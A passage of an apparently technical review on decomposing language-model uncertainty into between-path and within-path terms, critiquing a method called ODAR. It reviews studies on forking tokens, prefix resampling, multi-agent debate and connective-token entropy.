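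The uncorrected estimate always errs in favor of epistemic dominance, and with few continuations the error is large. If the true terms are 2 and 30, as in this example, the uncorrected share would on average be roughly:

| Continuations per path | Uncorrected share | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 6% |
| 5 | 21% | 6% |
| 10 | 14% | 6% |
| 25 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 | 7% | 6% |

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, describe the same bias in a related experiment. They asked five Llama and Gemma models to estimate quantities such as waiting times, and split the variance of the numerical answers into parts due to what the user wanted to know and how the prompt was phrased, plus a remainder. They collected about 1.77 million answers, aiming for 25 per prompt. Their rule of thumb is that an uncorrected split is reasonably stable only if most groups have at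 least 20 to 30 answers and very few have fewer than about 5.

With a statistical model that allows for the noise in group means, they needed far fewer. When they cut the number of answers per prompt from 25 to 5, the average remainder went from 45.8% to 45.5% of the variance, and the other two parts were just as stable. These are averages over many questions and five models, so a single question would give a much less precise result. (The remainder is variation among answers to an identical prompt, so it would contain both of ODAR's terms.)

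For a single question, the number of paths matters more than the number of continuations. With 20 paths and 10 continuations of each, the between-path term of 2 in the example would have a standard error of about 1.7 if surprisals are roughly normal, and nearly all of that error comes from having only 20 paths. Even a between-path term two standard errors above the estimate would make up only 15% of the variance. So 200 texts could be enough to reject epistemic dominance for one question, and testing a hundred questions would take 20,000 texts.

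A prefix design also needs a baseline. If all tokens vary independently and the reasoning does not differ between paths, fixing the first 200 of 1,000 tokens still gives a between-path share of 20%, because the wording of the prefix differs from path to path. A researcher can avoid this by counting only the surprisal of the continuation. The between-path term is then zero unless the prefix affects what comes later, but it is not quite the quantity in ODAR's assumption.

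Rewording whole solutions is harder to do correctly. To apply the law of total variance, the texts for each path must appear in the proportions in which the model itself would write them. If a second model paraphrases the solutions, it may produce sentences to which the first model assigns very low probability, which would distort the within-path term. For paths defined by method or final answer, it is safer to generate many complete traces and sort them afterwards. The groups will then differ in size, which requires a slightly different correction.

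### The closest published splits

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, apply the law of total variance to the log-probability of single tokens, grouped by context, meaning the question and all the text before the token. The between-context term is the variance of the entropy across contexts, and the within-context term is the average varentropy. They use this split to argue that adding the entropy to a token's log-probability removes the between-context term, which makes it easier to tell a model's own text from other text. Because the contexts come from many different questions and a new one begins at every token, this split of surprisal can't show whether two ways of solving one problem differ in surprisal.

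*MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models that reason about images, comes closer to addressing the choice of reasoning path. It splits the variance of correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) into a part within reasoning chains and a part between them. It estimates the within-chain part as p(1 − p), where p is the model's overall success rate on a question, but this is the total variance. If half of a model's chains always lead to the right answer and the other half never do, p(1 − p) is 0.25, while the true within-chain variance is zero. *MMR1* uses measures of how much the chains' texts differ for the between-chain part. These don't measure that variance either, because chains with very different wording may all lead to the right answer.

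### Forks along a single trace

The idea of resampling from many points in a text predates ODAR. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) proposed that the outcome depends largely on a few "forking tokens", so resampling at one of them leads to very different answers and resampling elsewhere changes little. They tested this on seven tasks in four domains and found many examples. Some forking tokens were punctuation marks, which makes it hard to classify each token as either wording or reasoning, because a comma looks like wording but the answer can depend on it.

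In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan and colleagues resampled whole sentences to see how individual steps changed the outcome, as Bulut (2026) describes in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*.

*Forking Fast* (2026), a follow-up to the work on forking tokens, addresses sampling noise. With few samples per position, the estimated distribution of answers varies from one position to the next even where the true distribution is constant, and some of these changes look like forks. The correction W/n solves the same problem for variances. *Forking Fast* instead fits a statistical model in which the distribution stays nearly constant for long stretches and then changes suddenly.

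These experiments show that single choices can have large effects, which is necessary for epistemic dominance. But they don't measure the average within-path term, because the forking-token method starts from a single greedy trace, made by always taking the most probable token. That trace is not a random draw from the model's traces, and one trace can't show how much traces differ from each other.

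### Why answer entropy falls

For final answers, the counterpart of the variance split is the chain rule for entropy. Let A be the final answer and C the first k tokens of a trace. Then

H(A) = I(A; C) + H(A|C)

H(A) is the answer entropy before the model has written anything. H(A|C) is the answer entropy once the prefix is fixed, averaged over prefixes. The difference, I(A; C), is the mutual information between prefix and answer and corresponds to the between-path term.

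A longer prefix can't raise H(A|C), for the same reason that finer groups can't lower the between-path term. So if a researcher samples prefixes and continuations from the same model with the same settings, answer entropy must fall or stay level on average, and it must end near zero if traces state their answers. An experiment can show how early the entropy falls and whether the answers converge on the right one, but the fall itself is not evidence about how models reason.

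Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) studied the second question in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*. They prove that falling entropy need not make the correct answer more likely. Probability may instead concentrate on a wrong answer, such as 53 when the reasoning leaves out the overlap. They assume that, on average, steps which lower the answer entropy also raise the log-probability of the correct answer. They argue that training on correct solutions encourages this, though ordinary training on text doesn't guarantee it.

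They tested sixteen open models, with up to 34 billion parameters, on four datasets: the word problems in GSM8K and SVAMP, the multiple-choice science questions in ARC, and algebra problems from the harder MATH collection. For each question they generated one trace at a temperature of 0.7. They stopped at evenly spaced points along it, starting before the first token, and drew 16 continuations from each point. The answers to these continuations gave an estimate of the entropy and of the probability of the correct answer. They then calculated the correlation, along each trace, between the entropy and the surprisal of the correct answer. A positive correlation means that the correct answer tends to become more likely as the entropy falls. Some of the average correlations were:

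| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled 7B | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Further training usually raised the correlation. To test whether the training caused the change, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Gemma 2 2B on solutions to GSM8K problems, and its correlation went from negative to positive. They also shuffled the tokens within each prefix for four models, and the correlations fell from between 0.52 and 0.80 to between −0.13 and 0.02. The effect therefore depends on the prefix's meaning and not only on its length.

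They attribute the poor results on MATH to problems too hard for the smaller models. For the DeepSeek model, the 600-token limit may be another reason, since models of this type often write much longer traces. The researchers put every output without a readable answer into a single category. If many continuations were cut off before giving an answer, they would all count as the same answer, which would lower the entropy and the probability of the correct answer together.

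The correlations don't measure the size of the between-path part. The researchers also plot the information gained along a trace, but as a fraction of its final value, so the plots show when the information arrives but not how much there is. For models with high correlations, correct traces gain a larger fraction of the information early. Entropy also separates correct from incorrect traces well before the answer appears.

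Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues analyzed only the answers, but their design could have measured both of ODAR's terms. The 16 continuations from the empty prefix are complete answers, so the variance of their surprisal is an estimate of Var[L]. The variance across the 16 continuations from a later point is an estimate of the variance within one randomly drawn path. The difference between these two estimates would be very noisy for a single question, but averaged over a dataset it would estimate the average between-path term, even with only one trace per question. Their experiments took on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours, so a university group could afford a direct test.

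### How early the answer settles

Several experiments suggest that a short prefix can largely determine the outcome. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cut short the reasoning that models write before deciding whether to refuse a request, then sampled eight responses from each prefix. It measured the remaining variation as the average of 4q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of responses with one of the two outcomes, so an even split gives 1. After 20% of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2; a 95% to 5% split gives 0.19.

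The strength of this apparently strong evidence for variation between paths depends on how much the decision varied in the first place. If a model refuses a request in 95% of its runs whatever it writes first, the variation within prefixes is just as low, but there is almost none between them. Refusing a request is also very different from solving a math problem.

For reasoning tasks, *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that the median "critical prefix", roughly the part of a trace before the remaining steps become redundant, was at most five steps for every model and benchmark it tested. Redundancy was lower on harder MATH problems, so the answer may settle later in the trace on the kind of rigorous problem for which Ma and colleagues assume epistemic dominance.

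Bulut found that many prefixes leave the outcome open. He ran two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 MATH problems, cut their traces at points between 16 and 8,192 tokens, and drew four continuations from each cut. He then drew four more for 148 cases with mixed results, where some continuations succeeded and others failed. Over all eight attempts, 55 cases had at most two successes, 38 had at least six, and the other 55 were in between. Since he had selected these cases for their mixed results, some would look mixed by chance, but 58% were mixed again in the four new attempts alone. A model can therefore have a real chance of ending up either right or wrong after the first part of its reasoning is fixed. If the prefix is the path, this variation falls within paths, even though it clearly involves more than the choice of synonyms.

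*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) also reports a result that counts against reading the within-path term as wording. Its method cuts a finished reasoning trace partway through and regenerates the rest. The original answer reappears more often if it was correct than if it was wrong. Answers therefore vary more within the paths that led to mistakes, so when the path is a prefix, within-path variation is one sign of doubtful reasoning.

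Bulut also found that a short token limit on continuations can make early prefixes look less decisive than they are, and late ones more decisive. He allowed each continuation 1,024 tokens of reasoning, plus 512 for the answer. For some problems, the success rate jumped at the point in the trace where the remaining work began to fit within the limit, which could be mistaken for the model finding the key idea. When he raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the model could solve the same problems from prefixes of only 16 tokens. Continuations in a nested-sampling experiment should therefore have enough room to finish, and the limit should apply to the whole trace, so that texts with long and short prefixes follow the same distribution.

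Bulut compared continuing a trace with starting again, using the same total number of tokens, to separate the value of a prefix from the value of extra tokens. Continuing did better in all nine cases that allowed an exact comparison, by a median of 31 percentage points. Bulut had picked these traces because they were succeeding near the end, so the advantage is probably larger than for a typical trace. Even so, the result shows that what a model has already written can considerably change its chances of success.

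An experiment by Bulut also shows why such comparisons must be made within one question. He trained a simple classifier to predict success from the hidden state of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B after only four tokens. Its AUROC was 0.849 across different problems but 0.496, no better than guessing, among attempts at the same problem (22 problems with 256 attempts each), so it had learned which problems were hard. It did no better within problems at any later point up to 512 tokens, and a second classifier, trained to ignore differences between problems, reached at most 0.556 on average. A simple classifier can miss information that resampling would reveal, but these results give no sign that the opening lines usually determine whether the model succeeds.

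### Entropy along finished traces

Resampling takes a lot of compute, so some researchers estimate uncertainty about the answer directly from a model's token probabilities. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (Guo, 2025) used solutions to about 5,000 MATH problems, generated by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B. After each step, Guo gave a separate model, Qwen3-8B, the solution so far followed by the correct answer, and averaged the entropy of its predictions over the answer's tokens. In correct solutions, the entropy fell steadily. In incorrect solutions, it often stayed flat or rose in the subjects where the solving model was less accurate. In the easier subjects, it fell but stayed higher than in correct solutions.

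The entropy can rise here because the chain rule no longer guarantees that it falls when one model writes the solutions, another supplies the probabilities, and correct and incorrect solutions are averaged separately, as in Guo's study. The two groups also contain different problems, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap between them, as with Bulut's classifier. The study supports the idea that good reasoning narrows down the answer, but it doesn't measure how much the answers to one question vary between reasoning paths.

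*Think or Not?* (2025) prompted a model to answer after every reasoning step and measured the entropy of the probabilities it gave to the candidate answers. For QwQ-32B, the entropy fell during traces that ended correctly. On ProntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic problems, it rose and then fell. Questions that the model later answered correctly also had lower entropy before the reasoning began, which again points to differences between questions.

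In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) examined whether writing out the reasoning fixes the answer in advance. Four vision-language models answered 1,000 questions about whether a given object appears in a photograph, and Singal tested how well the entropy of the answer identified wrong "yes" answers. The AUROC was 0.899 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which answers directly, but 0.492 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons first. For the Thinking model, the average token entropy of the written reasoning was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.647. Singal concludes that this model's answer is already settled by the time the model states it, so any sign of uncertainty is in the reasoning.

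This fits the idea that uncertainty lies between paths, but only one of the three families of reasoning models showed the full effect. For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, the entropy of the answer still had an AUROC of 0.716. InternVL3-8B wrote out its reasoning for only half the questions, and on those the AUROC was 0.602. An AUROC near 0.5 shows only that the entropy no longer ranks wrong answers above right ones, so some entropy may still be present. The result for the Qwen model rests on 34 wrong answers. Singal used greedy decoding throughout, with one trace per question, and names random sampling as the most useful next experiment.

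### From answers to surprisal

These experiments make it plausible that much of the variation in final answers comes from differences between prefixes, at least once the prefixes are fairly long. But the result is trivial if the whole trace is fixed, because the trace usually states its answer. In a pilot test on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) sampled the final answer five times from the same finished reasoning, and all five answers agreed in 96.44% of cases.

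Measuring answer entropy, even well, can't replace measuring surprisal variance. Suppose the first 200 tokens of a trace determine whether the answer will be 47 or 53, with equal probability, so all of the answer entropy lies between the two paths. The next 800 tokens each add 1 nat² of independent variance, and their total surprisal is on average 10 nats higher on one path than on the other. For these 800 tokens, the between-path variance is (10/2)² = 25 nats² and the within-path variance is 800 nats², so the between-path share is 3%. If the average difference were 200 nats, the share would be 93%, but the answer entropy would be the same.

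Some of the data for a direct test are already public. The 256 attempts per problem that Bulut used come from a collection covering 128 MATH problems, and anyone can download the model that generated them. A researcher could compute the surprisal of each complete trace, group the traces by final answer, and estimate both terms without generating new text. The sampling temperature is unknown, so the computed probabilities might not match those used to generate the traces. Only 22 of the problems had enough variation between right and wrong answers for Bulut's comparison, so a larger study would need new traces for problems that the model solves some of the time.

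## Experiments comparing uncertainty between and within groups

Several teams have measured uncertainty between and within groups other than reasoning paths, such as debating agents or decoding settings. These experiments show how large the between-group share can get and which part tends to accompany mistakes, but they can't confirm that reasoning dominates the variance of surprisal.

### Debates between two models

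Qiao and colleagues had pairs of models debate problems from the MATH collection for five rounds. Each agent first solved the problem alone. In each later round, it read its partner's previous solution and wrote a new one. Debate systems usually end with a vote, but Qiao and colleagues omitted it to track each agent's individual accuracy. They used seven models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama families, and paired some models with a copy of themselves.

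In every round they sampled several solutions from each agent (five according to the main text, sixteen according to an appendix) and kept only the final answers. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two agents' distributions over answers, and p̄ their average. Then

H(p̄) = JSD(p₁, p₂) + [H(p₁) + H(p₂)]/2

where H is entropy and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much distributions differ. For two agents it runs from 0 bits, if their distributions are the same, to 1 bit, if they never give the same answer. The equation is exact, because it is the chain rule for entropy with the agent as the group.

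Suppose two agents debate the problem about multiples of 3 and 5, where the correct answer is 47 and the only other answer is 53. The table shows one possible start and three possible outcomes, with entropies in bits.

| Stage | Agent A answers 47 | Agent B answers 47 | Total | Between agents | Within agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 30% | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| A convinces B | 90% | 80% | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
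| Both become confused | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B convinces A | 5% | 5% | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |

The disagreement between the agents disappears in all three outcomes, including the two bad ones. Qiao and colleagues found the same pattern in real debates, where disagreement generally fell from round to round whether or not the agents were moving toward the correct answer.

The entropy within agents largely separated success from failure. It stayed low or fell in successful debates and stayed high or grew in failed ones, which often involved weaker models such as those from the Llama family. Qiao and colleagues plot the two parts as curves without printing their values, so the result shows their direction but not their exact shares. This signal would miss the case in the last row of the table, where two agents settle on the same wrong answer and both kinds of entropy are low.

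Pairs of different models disagreed more at the start than pairs of copies, and they gained more from debating as long as the entropy within agents stayed under control. Qiao and colleagues also offer a theorem that a different model's message is more informative than a copy's, but the theorem assumes that the different model's message adds more new information, which is nearly the same as the conclusion.

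In the first round, two copies of a model see the same prompt and have the same weights, so their true distributions are identical and the between-agent part is zero. Small samples will still differ by chance, which makes the estimated disagreement too high on average. If the model is evenly split between two answers, the estimate averages about 0.09 bits with five samples from each copy and about 0.02 bits with sixteen. The procedure that Qiao and colleagues describe doesn't correct for this error. The error is larger when there are more possible answers and shrinks as the answers converge, so it could account for some of the apparent fall in disagreement between copies.

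The uncertainty within agents includes switches between reasoning paths, so the finding fits ODAR's idea that uncertainty about the reasoning accompanies mistakes. But it doesn't show epistemic dominance, the claim that reasoning contributes more to the variance than wording, because differences in wording disappear once only the final answers are kept.

Qiao and colleagues come closer to ODAR in a second formula, which splits a single agent's answer entropy by its "latent belief". This belief covers the theorems, plans and candidate answers the agent is considering, so it resembles a reasoning path. They consider it intractable to compute for large models and measure only the split between agents.

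When two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct debated, their answers became more accurate over the rounds while their text became less predictable, as measured by token entropy. This is a difficulty for scores that use token probabilities. However, the comparison is between rounds with different prompts, whereas ODAR compares candidates for the same question.

A second study of debates, *The Value of Variance* (2026), measures uncertainty within agents, between agents and in the whole system's output. It reports that these measures reliably indicate failures on several benchmarks. Disagreement between agents may therefore still be a useful warning, even though it also fades in debates that go wrong.

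### Training agents to debate

Qiao and colleagues used their analysis to design a training method called UMAD. It builds on a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and training makes the solutions that score above the group's average more likely. UMAD makes two changes:

- It multiplies the size of each update by exp(−0.25u), where u is how many standard deviations the solution's mean token surprisal lies above the group's average. A solution one standard deviation above the average gets a weight of 0.78, and one that far below it gets 1.28. Confident correct solutions therefore earn the largest rewards, and confident mistakes incur the largest penalties.
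- It gives an agent a bonus if its solution raises its partner's accuracy in the next round.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct together with the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 7,500 MATH problems, using debates of two rounds. They then tested the pair in debates of five rounds on five sets of math problems, from grade-school exercises to competition problems. The weaker agent's average accuracy after the last round was:

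| Training | Accuracy of the weaker agent |
|---|---|
| None | 54.8% |
| Reinforcement learning in debates, without the two changes | 60.2% |
| Reinforcement learning for each agent separately | 60.2% |
| Surprisal weighting only | 55.9% |
| Bonus for helping the partner only | 53.5% |
| UMAD (both changes) | 66.5% |

Before the debate began, the weaker agent scored 37.6% after UMAD and 38.8% without any training. So UMAD didn't make it better at solving problems alone, but seems to have taught it to make better use of a stronger partner's solutions. The stronger agent did not benefit in the same way. It reached 65.8% with UMAD and 67.8% when each agent trained separately.

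Entropy within agents fell over the rounds after UMAD training, as Qiao and colleagues had intended. This fall may not have caused the gains, because rewarding correct answers can also make answers more uniform. In debates, the surprisal weighting alone did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, so it seems to help only with the bonus. It also uses the mean surprisal of a solution rather than the variance, so its success would not support ODAR's variance penalty.

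### Decoding settings in creative writing

*The Geometry of Creative Variability* (Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann, 2025) reports large between-group shares in fiction, where no answer is correct. A large share is therefore not unique to rigorous reasoning, and finding one does not by itself support ODAR's account. Four models each wrote ten stories for each of 500 prompts from a writing community on Reddit, under each of five decoding settings, for a total of 100,000 stories. A decoding setting is a rule for drawing tokens, such as using a temperature of 0.7 or drawing only from the 40 most probable tokens.

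For each set of ten stories, they measured how much the stories differed from one another in meaning, vocabulary and grammar. They then split the variance of these diversity scores into a part between decoding settings and a part within them:

| Model | Type | Between settings | Within settings | Between-setting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Base | 0.233 | 0.091 | 72.0% |
| GPT2-XL | Base | 0.137 | 0.074 | 64.9% |
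| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.229 | 0.224 | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.081 | 0.124 | 39.4% |

Garces Arias and colleagues suggest that the instruction-tuned models behave more stably across settings. That fits Mistral but not Llama, whose variance between settings is almost the same as Gemma's. Llama's between-settings share of the variance is lower because its variance within settings is more than twice as large as Gemma's. Since a change in either variance can change the share, an experiment on reasoning paths should report both variances, not only the share.

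The shares also depend on which settings the researchers chose. Suppose four of the five settings produced the same average diversity and the fifth, a temperature of 1.2, produced more. Leaving out the fifth would reduce the between-setting share to zero. Sampling reasoning paths from the model avoids this problem, because the model's probabilities then determine how much each path counts.

This study reduces the ten stories for each prompt to a set of diversity scores, and "within" refers to the variance of those scores across prompts. A model that wrote ten very different stories for every prompt, with the same diversity scores each time, would have no variance within settings. So the figures of 39% to 72% are not comparable with a between-path share for one question, but they do show that a between-group term can be large when nothing is in dispute.

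### Prompts, weights and sampling

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, compared three sources of variation by changing one at a time:

- **Input ambiguity.** Another model paraphrased each question five times, and the model under test answered each version once.
- **Knowledge gaps.** Five versions of the model, each with a small add-on to its weights trained from a different random start, answered the same question.
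- **Decoding randomness.** One model answered the same question five times with random sampling.

In each case they grouped the five answers by meaning and calculated the semantic entropy. They then tested how well each entropy predicted wrong answers on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and on the math word problems of GSM8K. The AUROCs were:

| Task | Model | Input ambiguity | Knowledge gaps | Decoding randomness |
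|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

Taparia and colleagues conclude that the dominant source of uncertainty depends on the task and the model's size. By "dominant" they mean the source that best predicts mistakes, which need not be the largest. They also point out that the three entropies overlap and don't add up to a total. For instance, an ambiguous question can also make the sampled answers more varied. The values in the table are therefore not shares of the total uncertainty.

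Model size has no steady effect. Among the Gemma 3 models on TriviaQA, decoding randomness was the better predictor at 1 billion parameters, and input ambiguity was better at 12 and 27 billion. The two signals together also predicted errors well, with 17% of answers wrong when both were low and 83% wrong when both were high.

The results for GSM8K look bad for any method that relies on repeated sampling. Decoding randomness was hardly better than guessing for Llama, and Gemma's wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than its correct ones. Taparia and colleagues suggest that models make reasoning mistakes confidently. They may be right, but their test of correctness suits math poorly. They counted an answer as correct if its overlap score with the reference answer, based on the longest common sequence of words, was at least 0.3. A solution can easily score that high and still end in a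 different number, so these four rows would be much stronger evidence if the questions were trivia.

Only decoding randomness corresponds to anything in ODAR's formula, and it combines both of the formula's terms, to the extent that they affect the answer's meaning. The trivia results therefore show that a system can miss signs of a mistake if it measures only how the model's output varies for one prompt. Rewording the question revealed mistakes that ODAR's two terms could not reveal, whatever their relative size.

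### Mistakes that one model repeats

Taparia and colleagues give an example of a mistake that sampling doesn't reveal. When they asked Gemma 3 27B for Walter Matthau's first movie, it consistently answered "The Gangster", although the correct answer is "The Kentuckian".

Independent sampling alone can produce such agreement on a wrong answer. If a model answers 53 with a probability of 0.8, about 26 of 32 independent samples will be 53. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether independent sampling accounts for the agreement in real samples. They looked at runs of repeated answers in which the most common answer was wrong. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer from the other runs and simulated new runs from those probabilities.

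For five open models, the simulated answers agreed about as strongly as the real ones on both AIME competition problems and GPQA-Diamond's multiple-choice science questions. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on the science questions but only 59% to 78% on AIME. The gap closed when Zhang and colleagues allowed the probabilities to differ from run to run. They sampled the open models themselves under fixed settings, but the GPT-4.1 data came from a public collection that doesn't record the temperature, so the difference may come from how the data were collected and not from the models.

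If settings changed between runs, anyone estimating the two variance terms from existing data could mistake the resulting differences for differences between reasoning paths.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared several models to catch the mistakes that one of them repeats, as a shorter workshop paper, *Uncovering Confident Failures* (2025), had proposed. They score the similarity of two responses and define

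within-model term = 1 − average similarity between two responses of the same model

total = 1 − average similarity between this model's responses and those of other models

between-model term = total − within-model term

Suppose similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones. If one model always answers 53 and the others always answer 47, the within-model term is 0 and the between-model term is 1, which is the warning we want. If the model instead answers 47 in 70% of its runs and 53 in the rest, while the others still always answer 47, the within-model term is 1 − (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.42 and the total is 0.30, so the between-model term is −0.12. The terms of a variance or entropy split can't be negative. The three quantities are therefore useful as scores, but the between-model term can't be treated as a share of the total.

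Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. They compared ten responses from one model with two responses from each of the five, so both methods used ten samples. Adding the between-model term raised the average AUROC on every task, including by 0.13 on translation from German and 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The between-model term was most informative where the model seemed most certain. Among the 5% of responses with the lowest within-model term, disagreement between models was clearly higher for wrong responses than for correct ones.

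The method also raised AUROC on short factual questions for larger commercial models of the time, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The combined score helped less on GSM8K. When each model answered only the 80% of questions about which it seemed most certain, accuracy was 54.2% with the combined score and 54.8% with the within-model term alone. On HotpotQA, the combined score raised accuracy from 66.2% to 69.2%. Averaged over all such cutoffs, the error on GSM8K did improve, from 0.391 to 0.335. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the weak results to tasks where correct responses can look quite different. Two correct solutions by different methods then count as a disagreement. For math problems, comparing only the final answers would avoid this.

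Disagreement between models predicted mistakes best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. When the models succeeded on different questions, a correct response often differed from the others' wrong ones and so looked uncertain.

Models also share mistakes. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Comparing models for disagreement will therefore catch some repeated mistakes but miss many others.

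ODAR's variance penalty can't reflect disagreement between models, because Var[L] describes only one model. ODAR has solutions from both GPT-5.1 and Claude for every question above its lowest difficulty level. It could compare their final answers without generating more text, but its score doesn't depend on whether the candidates agree.

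## How much token-level uncertainty is about wording

ODAR's score depends on token probabilities along a single trace, so if most of the uncertainty is between words like "so" and "thus", the score mainly measures phrasing. Researchers have found that many of the most uncertain tokens in reasoning traces are connectives such as "wait" and "thus". They disagree about whether the choice of connective is just wording or a decision about what to do next.

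### Three choices in one token

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, divide a model's vocabulary into two groups. Scaffold tokens are 71 listed connectives, formatting tokens and punctuation. All other tokens count as content, including numbers and mathematical operators. If q is the total probability of the scaffold tokens at some position, the entropy of the next token is

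H = H_b(q) + q·H_S + (1 − q)·H_C

The first term, H_b(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), is the uncertainty about whether a scaffold token or a content token comes next. H_S is the entropy over scaffold tokens if one of them comes next, and H_C is the corresponding entropy for content tokens. The decomposition is the chain rule for entropy with two groups, so it is exact for any list of scaffold tokens.

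Papamichalis and Ruane construct an example with two positions. At the end of a step, the model is equally likely to write a scaffold token or a content token. It is about as unsure which scaffold token to use as if it had five equally likely ones, but it has almost decided on the content. In nats, the three parts are

0.693 + 0.805 + 0.042 = 1.540

In the middle of a calculation, a scaffold token is unlikely but several content tokens are plausible:

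0.098 + 0.033 + 1.316 = 1.447

The first position has higher total entropy, but its entropy over content, H_C, is only 0.083 nats, compared with 1.343 at the second. Using total entropy to find important decisions would therefore select the wrong position if those decisions are about content.

### Measurements on small models

Papamichalis and Ruane measured the three parts in 23 configurations of 13 models, none larger than 3 billion parameters. They used GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. Some models wrote their own traces, while others only assigned probabilities to the tokens of existing solutions. In each configuration, the researchers took the fifth of positions with the highest entropy and counted how often the first two parts together exceeded the content part. The last column gives this count as a percentage:

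| Model and text | Mean entropy (nats) | Scaffold or content? | Which scaffold token? | Which content token? | High-entropy positions with a larger scaffold side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GSM8K solutions | 2.89 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 86.0% | 0.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B, GSM8K solutions | 1.86 | 10.9% | 9.7% | 79.4% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K solutions | 0.49 | 18.8% | 7.7% | 73.5% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K solutions | 0.71 | 18.1% | 14.7% | 67.2% | 27.6% |
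| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K solutions | 0.79 | 19.4% | 20.9% | 59.7% | 41.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, own MATH-500 traces | 0.45 | 19.4% | 19.3% | 61.2% | 38.7% |

On existing solutions, the scaffold side was larger at 0–3% of the high-entropy positions for GPT-2 and Pythia, 19–24% for Qwen2.5 models without special mathematical training, and 26–41% for models trained on mathematics. The last group includes the distilled model, which learned from a larger reasoning model's traces. For models that wrote their own traces, the range was 33–39%.

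The scaffold side makes up a larger share of the uncertainty in the distilled model than in GPT-2 because the content side falls much further, from about 2.5 nats per token to 0.47. The scaffold side itself falls from about 0.41 nats to 0.32, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models are more uncertain about connectives. Within the Qwen family, however, the scaffold side grows from 0.13 nats in the general model to 0.32 in the distilled one. These released models may differ in several ways, so the comparison can't establish which part of the training caused the growth.

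The percentages also depend heavily on the list of scaffold tokens. When Papamichalis and Ruane added 81 function words, such as articles and prepositions, the figure in the last column rose from 0.4% to 28.9% for Pythia-410M. For the distilled model's own GSM8K traces, the content part fell from 62.2% to 31.3% of mean entropy. Meaningful comparisons between models therefore require the same list, and no single percentage can be called the share of wording.

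The content part also includes some wording choices, such as "total" or "sum", or one notation for a fraction over another. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) found many pieces of formulas, such as "frac" and "sqrt", among the high-entropy tokens. Some of these choices may change the mathematics, while others may change only how it is written.

### High-entropy tokens as forks

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) treat the same connectives as the places where reasoning branches. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, they had Qwen3-8B write more than a million tokens on AIME competition problems. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% exceeded 0.672 nats. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "suppose" and "assume". Word endings and pieces of code or formulas often had the lowest. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking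 tokens".

One test of this interpretation changed the temperature only at positions with entropy above 0.672 nats, or only at the others. Lowering it at the high-entropy positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it at the others. Raising it at the high-entropy positions gave much better results than raising it at the others, where a higher temperature could make the model write nonsense.

In a second test, they trained models with reinforcement learning, updating them only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on all tokens, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B by 7.71 percentage points on the 2024 AIME and 11.04 on the 2025 AIME. For the 8B model, the two methods performed about equally. Training on the other 80% of tokens worked much worse.

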